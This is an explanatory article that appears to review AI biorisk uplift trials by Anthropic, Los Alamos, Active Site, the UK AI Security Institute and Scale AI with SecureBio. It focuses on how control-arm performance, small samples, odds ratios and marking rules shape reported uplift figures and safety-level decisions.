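| 15% | 48 points | 4.2 | 42% | 75% |
| 20% | 43 points | 3.2 | 56% | 100% |
| 22.5% | 40.5 points | 2.8 | 63% | 112.5% |
| 25% | 38 points | 2.5 | 70% | 125% |
| 30% | 33 points | 2.1 | 84% | 150% |
| 40% | 23 points | 1.6 | 112% | 200% |

With the actual control score of 25%, Opus 4's uplift ratio stayed below the lower threshold of 2.8. It would have reached the threshold if the control group had averaged 22.5%. In a group of ten, one person scoring zero instead of 25% would lower the average by that much.

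A high control score can also make the threshold impossible to reach, because it limits how large the ratio can be. If the control arm scored 40% on a scale that stopped at 100%, a model that helped everyone write a perfect plan would have a ratio of only 2.5 and would be judged an acceptable risk.

### The error from a group of ten

The control score is an average from a small group, so another ten people would probably have produced a different one. Anthropic reports the average as 25% ± 13% but does not explain the margin in its account of the trial. It could be the standard deviation, which describes how much individual scores varied, or it could be the standard error or a 95% confidence interval, which both describe the uncertainty of the average.

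Suppose the margins are standard deviations and each arm had ten people. The standard error of each average is then 13 ÷ √10, or about 4.1 points. An error of that size matters much more in the control arm:

- If the control average falls from 25% to 20.9%, the ratio rises from 2.5 to 3.0. If it increases to 29.1%, the ratio falls to 2.2.
- If the model average moves by the same 4.1 points, the ratio changes only to 2.4 or 2.7.

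A standard approximation combines the two errors:

**(relative error of the ratio)² ≈ (control error ÷ control score)² + (model error ÷ model score)²**

For Opus 4, this gives (4.1 ÷ 25)² + (4.1 ÷ 63)² = 0.027 + 0.004 = 0.031. The square root is about 0.18, so the ratio has a standard error of about 18%. The control arm contributes more than four-fifths of the squared error, although both averages have the same uncertainty in points.

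This gives the ratio a 95% range of roughly 1.8 to 3.6. If Anthropic's margins are 95% confidence intervals, the range widens to about 1.4 to 4.4. If they are standard errors, it widens to about 0.8 to 7.5. The threshold of 2.8 lies inside all three ranges, so the trial could not establish whether Opus 4 was above or below it.

The absolute gain is easier to interpret. Under the first assumption, it was 38 points with a 95% range of about 27 to 49. If the two groups were comparable to begin with, the trial therefore gives good evidence that Opus 4 helped people write higher-scoring plans, but much weaker evidence for any particular ratio.

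### From the ratio to the release of Opus 4

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic assigns models to AI Safety Levels, each with its own security measures and restrictions on use. Level 3 (ASL-3) applies to a model if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

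Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable. The threshold alone would have counted against stricter safeguards, but Anthropic judged the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". That judgment was sensible given the uncertainty in the ratio. Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution and Sonnet 4 under the less strict ASL-2. Sonnet 4 was a clearer case because its range, about 1.2 to 2.4 if the margins are standard deviations, was entirely below 2.8.

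The ratio contributed to the decision but did not determine it, because other evidence supported the same conclusion. Deloitte's specialists questioned the models directly and found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in parts of the process of acquiring a weapon. On one of two long automated virology tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.83, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as a sign of ASL-3 ability, while Sonnet 4 scored 0.55.

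For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had also set an absolute threshold in advance, an average score of 80% in the model arm. This threshold does not depend on the control score, so a weak control group cannot distort it. But participants could also reach it on a task that most people can do with a search engine. Anthropic does not mention the 80% threshold in its account of the Claude 4 trial, where the average score with Opus 4 was 17 points below it.

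A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under the post *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, welcomed these numerical thresholds but asked why they were in the system card and not in the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy refers only to significant assistance. Thresholds that exist only in system cards are easier to change from one model to the next, and Anthropic later changed them.

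### Epoch AI's criticism

Ho and Berg (2025) examined the thresholds in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They pointed out that five times a control score of 25% is 125%. The upper threshold therefore makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%. Anthropic had not said what range the scores could take, published the rubric, or explained where the thresholds came from.

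Anthropic gave a second form of the upper threshold, "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, which Ho and Berg also found unclear. They suggested it might mean the absolute gain divided by the model score. That would be the same threshold, because a fivefold increase from 20 to 100 is a gain of 80, or 0.8 of the model score. If raw uplift means the absolute gain, Opus 4 would have needed to score 25 + 80 = 105%. The scale ends at 100%, so no model could have reached the upper threshold under either definition.

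The earlier system card may explain part of this. In it, Anthropic wrote that the figures of 2.8 and 5 came from an analysis of "real-world" uplift, and that it adopted similar figures for written plans to be cautious. A success rate can rise fivefold when it starts low, for example from 1% to 5%, but not when people already score 25% without help, because the result would exceed 100%. Using a similar threshold for written plans is cautious only if written tests produce larger ratios than real attempts would, and a high control score can prevent that.

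Ho and Berg accepted that publishing some details could help attackers, but saw no such reason to withhold the range of possible scores. They argued that readers had to take such results largely on trust, even though AI developers have an incentive to test too little or underreport dangerous abilities. They still considered the ASL-3 safeguards largely justified, because the available evidence could not rule out the risk.

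Three months later, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) defended the trials without addressing the problem of the 125% score. Anthropic argued that researchers should compare AI with "the most easily accessible alternative", which it took to be the internet. That choice fits Anthropic's decision to measure change since 2023, but it was questionable by 2025, when free chatbots were about as accessible as a search engine.

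Anthropic also presented its results as an update to RAND's null result and attributed the difference to better models. Models had certainly improved, but Anthropic's trial also removed the safeguards and gave participants two days instead of seven weeks, which left the control arm less time to catch up.

In the same article, Anthropic disclosed a small laboratory trial from 2024 with eight participants. The trial found no sign of uplift, but participants who had only the internet did surprisingly well on the basic procedures, which left little room for Claude to improve performance. Anthropic drew no firm conclusion about uplift from the trial.

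### Virology trials with experts

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports a different trial, in which participants with doctorate-level expertise wrote a protocol for reconstructing a virus that is difficult to make. It concerned ASL-4, the level for models that could substantially help a state weapons programme. The control arm again had only the internet. Anthropic set its thresholds in advance at an uplift ratio above 2 or an average in the model arm of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18.

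Anthropic gives the model scores and ratios but no control scores in the text. Dividing one by the other recovers them approximately.

| Model | Time allowed | Model score | Uplift ratio | Implied control score | Absolute gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not reported | 0.403 | 1.32 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.498 | 1.82 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.668 | 1.97 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

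Both arms of the Opus 4.5 trial had twice as much time as those in the Opus 4 trial, and Anthropic says this raised the control score. The absolute gain was almost 50% larger with Opus 4.5 than with Opus 4, but the ratio was only 8% larger because the control score was also higher.

Opus 4.5 fell just short of the threshold. With a control score of 0.334 instead of about 0.339, its ratio would have been 2. The two-day control score of 0.27 would have given a ratio of about 2.4, but that comparison would have been unfair because the people with Opus 4.5 had two more days to work. Anthropic was right to compare each model with the control group from its own trial, but the length of the trial may have affected which side of the threshold the result fell on.

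Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports another round of the virology trial, lasting three days. People with Opus 4.6 scored 0.52 on average. Anthropic gives 0.61 for Opus 4.5, compared with 0.668 in its previous card, and does not explain the difference. Opus 4.6 users had one day less than Opus 4.5 users, so their lower score does not show that the newer model was less helpful.

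For this trial, Anthropic dropped the ratio threshold and kept only the threshold for critical failures. It lowered that threshold from 4.5 to 1.8, so a model had to do better than before to raise concern. Anthropic said the new figure better reflected the obstacles people would meet when turning a written protocol into laboratory work. Participants with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, well above both figures.

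A second trial in the same card covered creative biology. Anthropic divided 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology into an internet-only control arm and a model arm, and gave them up to 20 hours over three days. The model arm scored about twice as high. But Anthropic found no significant difference between people using Opus 4.6 and people using its predecessor, Opus 4.5, which was already public.

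### Mythos Preview and later models

Anthropic repeated the virology trial for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, and added a trial about a catastrophic biological scenario. *Section 2*, a summary of the system card, gives average virology scores ranging from 0.27 for the control arm to 0.68 for "agentic Mythos Preview", a ratio of 2.5. "Agentic" usually describes a model that carries out many steps on its own, so it is unclear how much of the 0.68 reflects people's work with the model. If the model worked alone, the ratio does not measure human uplift.

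The second-hand figures still show how much the control score affects the ratio. The score of 0.68 is almost the same as the 0.668 that Anthropic first reported for Opus 4.5. Dividing 0.68 by the Opus 4.5 trial's control score of 0.34 would give a ratio of 2.0 instead of 2.5.

According to the same summary, people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, which would have crossed the old threshold of 4.5 but is far from the new one of 1.8. An unsigned wiki page, *Claude Mythos Preview*, describes the control arm as internet-only and gives it an average of 11.6 critical failures. The page is a weak source, and its figure for Opus 4.6 differs slightly from Anthropic's.

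By June 2026, Anthropic was relying on a broader judgement. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, includes no new uplift trial. Anthropic ran only automated biological tests because it judged that Opus 5 was no more capable than Mythos 5 in this area. The company already treats such models as able to help people with basic training make known weapons, and applies ASL-3 safeguards on that assumption. A precise uplift ratio measured against an internet-only control group would no longer change that decision.

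## Control participants in laboratory studies by Los Alamos, Active Site and the UK AI Security Institute

Laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people usually learn by watching and doing, such as keeping a sample free of contamination or recognising healthy cells by eye. The control arm's tools therefore matter differently in wet-lab and planning studies. A video of a procedure may add little to a written plan but greatly improve a beginner's chances of carrying it out in the laboratory.

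A study can also be uninformative if its control participants do too well or too badly. In Anthropic's small 2024 laboratory trial, participants with only the internet did so well that there was little room for Claude to improve their results. Los Alamos National Laboratory had a similar problem in 2025. Active Site chose tasks so hard that few people in either arm finished them.

### The Los Alamos pilot

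For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten Los Alamos employees with no wet-lab experience. Their task was a common procedure in which bacteria take up a piece of DNA and then produce a harmless protein. OpenAI provided technical help and access to ChatGPT, but none of the authors work there.

The researchers randomly assigned five people to each arm. Control participants could use any non-AI material on the internet, including scientific papers, suppliers' instructions and blogs. The model arm had the same internet access plus o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, and the researchers encouraged people to use its "deep research" mode. Everyone received the same task description, equipment and materials. The procedure took three days, and people who failed could try once more.

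| Result | Control arm | Model arm |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the procedure on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed it within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Completed it, and a test confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

These numbers are too small to show whether o1 helped. Four people succeeded on the first attempt. If o1 had made no difference, random assignment alone would have put at least three of them in the model arm about 26% of the time. With five people per arm, the arms would have to differ by four successes to reach p < 0.05. Romero-Severson and colleagues said that their sample was too small for statistically significant results and described their results as consistent with uplift, but the results are also consistent with no uplift.

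Experts helped participants who were stuck, a problem that a larger sample would not have solved. They could help someone using o1 write another prompt, and they gave brief guidance before a second attempt if someone had reached an impasse. The control arm therefore had the internet and occasional expert advice. Such help probably narrows the gap between the arms, because it most benefits people who would otherwise fail. The researchers warned against treating the control arm's success as an accurate measure of what people can do without AI.

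They concluded that the procedure had "low resolving power", meaning that so many people could complete it without AI that any benefit from AI would not show. They recommended tasks that few or no control participants can finish. If such a task is hard to find, they suggested adding obstacles such as a time limit, missing materials or mislabelled samples.

Researchers who follow this advice build uplift into the task, because they choose obstacles that people without AI will struggle to diagnose. The results would be informative about risk only if a real attacker would be likely to meet the same obstacles. A very low success rate among control participants also creates statistical problems, as Active Site found.

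Romero-Severson and colleagues learned more from watching people work. In an earlier version of the study, volunteers used ChatGPT with vision and voice, but many found it distracting and went back to text. Its instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. Switching to o1 seemed to fix this, although some people said its long answers slowed them down. The researchers argued that such observations should count as much as the numerical results. These observations help explain how a model helps or misleads a beginner, but measuring how much it helps requires a comparison with enough control participants.

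### The Active Site trial

Active Site ran a much larger trial from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 76 novices to a control arm and 77 to a model arm. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the trial.

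Participants attempted five tasks:

- measuring small volumes of liquid accurately
- growing human cells (cell culture)
- assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning)
- producing a harmless virus
- measuring the amount of RNA in a sample

Cell culture, cloning and virus production formed the "core sequence", which resembles the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was the share of people who succeeded at all three.

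Staff told participants what to achieve, but participants had to find their own methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. Assessors did not know which arm each sample came from. Active Site provided the laboratory and materials, so the trial did not test whether a novice could obtain them.

Before random assignment, all participants received four hours of training in how to use AI, including how to write prompts and deal with false answers. A difference between the arms would therefore reflect access to AI rather than the training.

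Participants in the model arm could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and, later, GPT-5. The developers switched off their safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous conversations. The tasks were also harmless, so refusals are less likely to explain these results than those of RAND's planning study.

### What the control arm could use

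Hong and colleagues list the control arm's resources in unusual detail.

| Resource | Control arm's access |
|---|---|
| Search engines, including image search | Allowed |
| Websites such as Wikipedia, YouTube and suppliers' pages | Allowed |
| Public databases and preprint servers | Allowed |
| Online courses and textbooks | Allowed |
| Question-and-answer sites, discussion forums and social media | Read only |
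| Chatrooms, messaging apps and email | Banned |
| AI chatbots and AI summaries in search results | Banned |

The model arm had the same resources as the control arm, plus AI. Both arms used study-supplied devices, and participants were not supposed to research the tasks between sessions. Active Site blocked AI tools on the control arm's devices and network, and only four control participants later reported using AI during the study.

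This list shows that Active Site compared AI with a broad set of free learning materials, including video, but without anyone to answer questions. That makes the result much easier to interpret than one measured against "basic internet resources", which is how Anthropic described the control arm in its planning trials.

### Completion rates

Model users were slightly less likely than control participants to complete the core sequence, but did better on four of the five individual tasks.

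| Task | Control arm | Model arm | Absolute gain | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% | 4.2 points | 1.05 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 points | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 points | 0.85 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 6.3 points | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 3.8 points | 1.58 |
| **Core sequence** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **−1.4 points** | **0.79** |

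None of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest (p = 0.059), and model users also succeeded at it about six days earlier. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, significantly more model users than control participants succeeded at cell culture (79.7% versus 62.5%, p = 0.025). That comparison is somewhat weaker evidence, because AI could have affected who kept attending. However, there is no obvious sign that it did, since 64 people in each arm met the attendance requirement.

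Hong and colleagues also combined the five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Both intervals include no effect and a doubling of the success rate.

The researchers added this analysis after the trial because so few people had completed the tasks, and it is therefore less convincing than a planned one. The factor of 1.42 also does not apply equally to every task. Success at measuring liquids could not have risen by that much, because almost 78% of the control arm already succeeded.

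Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps. The clearest sign that the models helped was that a larger share of model users than control participants completed every step except the final step of cloning. In the cloning task, model users requested their first materials sooner than control participants but requested the correct ones at a similar rate. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or materials. AI therefore seems to have helped people start the work without reliably helping them finish it.

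### What video does to measured uplift

In exit surveys, participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and model users rated it above any single AI model. Model users may still have found AI more useful than video overall, because they may have divided their votes among ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They also used AI more often than any single website.

Even so, the survey suggests that control participants had a strong substitute for part of what AI could offer. Hong and colleagues suggested that people may learn skills such as sterile technique and judging cell health more easily from a demonstration than from text.

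An invented example shows how allowing video can change the measured uplift. The percentages are success rates.

| | Without AI | With AI | Absolute gain | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text sources only | 30% | 55% | 25 points | 1.8 |
| Text sources and video | 55% | 65% | 10 points | 1.2 |

The AI model is the same in both rows, but its measured benefit is smaller in the second because people can learn some of the same things from video. Active Site's trial corresponds to the second row, and nobody has run the equivalent of the first with the same tasks. However, AI and video together could produce more uplift than AI and text if AI helped people find the right video or understand what they had seen.

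Active Site's data are weak evidence that AI partly replaced video. In the control arm, an increase of one standard deviation in YouTube searches was associated with 1.62 times the odds of success at cell culture (95% interval 0.99 to 2.67), compared with 1.08 times in the model arm. However, the difference between the arms could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38), and people who searched more may have been more diligent.

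Including video was the right choice for estimating what AI adds to a novice's existing resources, because video is free and a real novice would use it. But the trial used ordinary laboratory techniques, which teachers and equipment suppliers often demonstrate online. Rarer procedures may have fewer useful videos, so AI could add more for those if it could explain them well enough.

### Forums and human help

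Control participants could read old forum discussions but could not ask anyone a question. A real beginner without AI could post on a forum, email a supplier or ask a friend with laboratory experience. The ban on asking other people applied to both arms, but it limited model users less because they could ask the AI instead. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of the models' knowledge and of having any source that answers questions.

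Hong and colleagues wanted to simulate a novice learning without outside help. This is reasonable for someone with a harmful aim, who might avoid asking people for fear of raising suspicion. It is less realistic for the early, harmless skills in the trial, since a question about growing cells would be unlikely to attract attention on a biology forum.

Active Site's ban on human help probably made AI look more useful than it would have if control participants could have asked people for help, so the ban cannot explain why the study found no significant uplift. In the Los Alamos pilot, experts helped participants in both arms, which may have hidden some of o1's benefit. Neither study let control participants consult a knowledgeable person whenever they wanted, so neither can show how AI compares with an experienced friend or tutor.

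### The effect of a low control success rate

Active Site had planned for 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the model arm to complete the core sequence, or about 14 and 31 people in groups of this size. Five people in the control arm and four in the model arm completed it.

| Task | Control arm, planned | Control arm, actual | Model arm, planned | Model arm, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55.3% | 58% | 68.8% |
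| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18.4% | 85.5% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 42% | 11.8% | 63% | 18.2% |
| **Core sequence** | **18.8%** | **6.6%** | **40.4%** | **5.2%** |

The control arm did about as well at cell culture as the planning figures assumed. Nearly all of its shortfall against those figures came from cloning and virus production. Active Site had assumed AI would help most with cloning, with a gain of 27 points.

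A low success rate reduces statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size. When only a few people succeed, one or two more or fewer successes can change the result considerably. If two fewer control participants and two more model users had completed the core sequence, the uplift ratio would have been about 2.0 instead of 0.79.

Hong and colleagues calculated the power of the trial at the actual control success rate. They used the odds of success, which are the number of people who succeed divided by the number who fail:

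- If AI doubled the odds, the success rate would rise from 6.6% to about 12.3%. The trial had a 36% chance of detecting that.
- If AI tripled the odds, the success rate would rise to about 17.4%. The trial had a 73% chance of detecting that.

Active Site chose its sample size to have a 90% chance of detecting the planned increase from 18.8% to 40.4%, which also amounts to almost tripling the odds. The trial therefore still had a good chance of detecting a near-tripling of the odds, but would probably have missed a doubling.

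The control arm's low completion rate limits what the result can rule out, but it does not explain why so few model users finished. If 40% of the model arm had completed the core sequence, the difference from the control arm's 6.6% would have been unmistakable. The model arm fell much further short of the plan than the control arm did.

*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's summary of the trial, attributes the low completion rate partly to the need to succeed at three separate tasks. But success at these tasks was not independent, since five of the nine control participants who produced the virus also succeeded at cloning, compared with 18% of the whole control arm. A few capable or persistent people therefore had a large influence on the main result, and an uneven split of them between the arms could have hidden a real effect or created a false one.

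Active Site's experience suggests a drawback to Los Alamos's advice to choose tasks that hardly any control participants can complete. Such tasks leave plenty of room for a large effect, but a study needs many more participants to detect a modest effect. Both groups support measuring progress through smaller steps, which reduces this problem because more participants complete at least some of the steps.

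### What forecasters expected from the control arm

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 77 people who did not yet know the result to forecast it. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The table gives their median forecasts for completion of the core sequence.

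| Group | Control arm | Model arm | Absolute gain | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **−1.4 points** | **0.79** |

The gains and ratios compare the two medians, so they may differ from what a typical individual forecaster expected. The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups.

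Virology experts' predictions were furthest from the actual completion rates. They expected almost a third of novices to complete the core sequence with only the internet, perhaps because routine laboratory work seems easier to people who do it often. Yet they expected the smallest relative benefit from AI. The superforecasters predicted the control arm's result closely but wrongly expected AI to double it. The groups of forecasters were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

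The forecasts show that experts had disagreed about the baseline as well as about AI. A co-author of the trial, writing for the research non-profit METR, considered the new baseline one of the trial's main benefits. It will help researchers interpret later results, such as a finding that AI adds 15 percentage points. However, the baseline is specific to these tasks, this laboratory and eight weeks of part-time work, and it will change as people gain access to better free resources.

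After learning the result, 65 of the forecasters reconsidered the risk of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a later trial in which 25% of the model arm and 5% of the control arm succeeded, the median rose to 0.7%. The forecasters thus treated the trial as relevant to real risk, but did not expect a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to increase that risk fivefold.

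The result also applies only to the models of mid-2025 and to novices with little training in using them. The co-author writing for METR pointed out that such trials measure the combination of a model's ability and people's skill at using it, so they may underestimate what a more practised user could achieve. In Active Site's trial, 40% of participants in the model arm never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their work. Over the eight weeks, model users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while control participants became more convinced that it would have helped.

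### The UK AI Security Institute's studies

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a planning study in which non-experts used AI to write laboratory protocols for viral recovery, the process of recreating a virus. Their odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times those of "a group using the internet alone" (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

AISI's odds ratio of 4.7 compares the odds of success, so it does not mean that people were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. The uplift ratio also depends on the control arm's success rate, which AISI does not give with the result. The table shows the uplift ratio that an odds ratio of 4.7 would imply at different control success rates.

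| Control success rate | Model success rate | Absolute gain | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 3.5 points | 4.5 |
| 5% | 20% | 15 points | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 34 points | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 32 points | 1.6 |

The news site Transformer overlooked this distinction when it reported, in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, that AI made non-experts "almost five times more likely" to write a feasible protocol. That would be roughly true only if very few people in the control group had succeeded.

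Transformer also wrote that AISI had tested this ability in a real laboratory. AISI says the selected protocols it tested there were generated by AI and used to check its scoring system. It does not say that anyone carried out the protocols the non-experts wrote. The 4.7 figure is therefore evidence about written instructions and does not directly conflict with Active Site's finding that model users rarely completed the laboratory work.

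In its account of the study, AISI does not say whether "the internet alone" included video, forums, paid journals or AI summaries in search results. It also does not say how many people took part, how long they had, which models they used or how it assigned them to the two groups. The confidence interval indicates that the effect was probably not due to chance, but readers cannot judge how strong the control condition was.

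| | Los Alamos | Active Site | AISI protocol study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 153 | Not given |
| Task | Three-day laboratory procedure | Five laboratory tasks over eight weeks | Written protocol |
| Control arm's sources | Any non-AI material online | Detailed list of free online sources | "The internet alone" |
| Video | No specific rule reported | Allowed | Not stated |
| Forums | No specific rule reported | Read only | Not stated |
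| Human help | Experts helped people who were stuck | Banned | Not stated |
| Control success | 1 of 5 at first, 3 of 5 after two attempts | 6.6% for the core sequence | Not given |

AISI has disclosed even less about its own laboratory studies. It says that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM", but does not say how many succeeded or how people without AI performed. Some of those novices might have succeeded without the LLM. In Active Site's trial, more than half of the control arm succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected novices to find difficult.

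AISI also found that people who interacted more with the model during the experiment were more likely to succeed. The model could have helped them, but more motivated people may both ask more questions and do better work. Active Site found no clear relationship between how much people used AI and whether they succeeded at cell culture.

The two organisations' findings agree more closely on the models' weaknesses. In separate automated tests, AISI found that models could retrieve the genetic sequences needed to design a piece of DNA but struggled to complete the design, for example because they joined the sequences in the wrong order. Active Site's participants encountered similar errors in the cloning task, the only one in which the model arm did worse than the control arm.

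AISI said in its 2025 report that it aimed to publish more of its laboratory results. No title on the AISI blog up to late October 2026 announces them.

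## Novices solving biology problems on screen, with and without AI

In February 2026, Scale AI and SecureBio published a study of novices who solved biology problems on a computer. Zhang and colleagues reported that people with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than people with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). That number depends a good deal on how they calculated it, how they marked answers and which questions they chose.

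### The participants and their tasks

The problems came from eight benchmarks, sets of questions that developers normally give directly to AI models. Two groups of people attempted them, and all participants said they had little or no experience with complex biological experiments.

The first group was ten people, mostly from fields such as English, psychology and film. Over two months they worked through six of the benchmarks in a within-subjects design, alternating between working with and without AI, with a new question each time. The second group was 47 people with science backgrounds and programming experience. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one arm, usually for a single long task.

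| Benchmark | Group | Tasks | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Ten people, both conditions | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Ten people, both conditions | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Ten people, both conditions | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | Ten people, both conditions | 28 | 1.5 hours |
| World Class Biology | Ten people, both conditions | 20 | 6 hours |
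| Humanity's Last Exam | Ten people, both conditions | 18 | 4 hours |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (coding) | 47 people, one condition each | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | 47 people, one condition each | 1 | 13 hours |

The answers for six of the eight benchmarks therefore came from only ten novices. They may not all have been complete beginners, since one control participant's notes include a reference to past laboratory work.

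### What each arm could use

Control participants could use ordinary web search, with its AI summaries switched off, and "other information sources". Zhang and colleagues don't list the permitted websites as Active Site did, or say whether participants could read paid journals. In their notes, one control participant described resorting to Reddit, and another described reading software documentation and watching a whole video course to understand a single program.

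Participants in the model arm could search the web too, and had a chat tool connected to several models at once, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, but only 11% of participants used it. Participants could also send one request an hour to Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report, and they used it in 37.5% of the model arm's tasks.

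Participants had several models and could check one against another. One participant noticed that Claude and Gemini disagreed about a step and looked up the step. The study therefore measures how much the leading public models add in combination, whereas Anthropic's trials tested one model at a time.

The models kept their normal safeguards. An AI model read participants' notes and marked 10.4% of participants as describing trouble with safeguards. The researchers counted everyone else as having had none, so the paper's abstract overstates what people said when it states that 89.6% reported little difficulty obtaining sensitive information. The standard questions after each task did not cover refusals. The automated reading was also rough, since it recorded AI refusals for 22% of control participants, who had no AI.

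Effort may also have differed between the arms. Participants knew which arm they were in and could stop if they had made no real progress since their last 30-minute checkpoint. Most of those doing the written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues mention this as a reason not to cheat, but it also gave people little reason to persist without AI. Giving up early probably lowered the control arm's scores only slightly, however, because those scores barely changed over time.

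### Odds and accuracy

The paper labels the interval for the 4.16 figure "odds-ratio" and reports that AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. That is roughly a 3.4-fold increase in accuracy, so 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio rather than a ratio of accuracies.

If 4.16 were a ratio of accuracies, a control score of 5% would imply a model score of 5 × 4.16 = 20.8%, which nobody would describe as "over 17%". If it is a ratio of odds, the calculation works:

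- The control arm's odds are 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.053.
- Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219 for the model arm.
- Those odds correspond to an accuracy of 0.219 ÷ 1.219, or 18%.

Applying an odds ratio of 4.16 to a control score of 4.8%, which also rounds to 5%, gives a score of 17.3% with AI. So 4.16 is an odds ratio, like the AI Security Institute's figure of 4.7 for written protocols. The uplift ratio, which is the score with AI divided by the control score, is about 3.5, and its interval is roughly 2.4 to 5.3 with a control score of 5%.

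That is still a large uplift, and the interval is well above 1. But *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, repeated the figure as "roughly 4x more accurate", and other readers of the abstract will naturally do the same.

### Results by benchmark

The model arm scored higher on seven of the eight benchmarks. The table includes only results where the paper's text gives scores for both arms.

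| Task | Control arm | Model arm | Absolute gain | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 points | 4.0 |
| One of the three coding tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 points | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.9 |

The virology test has the highest ratio and the coding task has by far the largest gain. Fifteen people attempted each coding task, and the two scores on this one are consistent with one of six control participants and seven of nine model users solving it. The model arm also did significantly better on a second coding task, and nobody in either arm scored on the third.

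Strict marking helps explain the high ratios on the virology and pathogen tests. Each question lists several statements, and a person must pick out all the true ones to score anything. Suppose a question has five statements and a person judges each one separately. If they judge 55% of statements correctly without AI, they get the whole question right 5% of the time (0.55⁵). If AI raises their accuracy on statements to 77%, they get the whole question right 27% of the time (0.77⁵). The uplift ratio for the same people and the same AI would be 1.4 if graders marked single statements and 5.4 if they marked whole questions.

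Zhang and colleagues also measured how many changes each answer would need to become correct, which gives credit for partly right answers. The model arm was ahead on this measure too at every checkpoint. Its lead therefore doesn't depend on strict marking, although the size of the ratio does.

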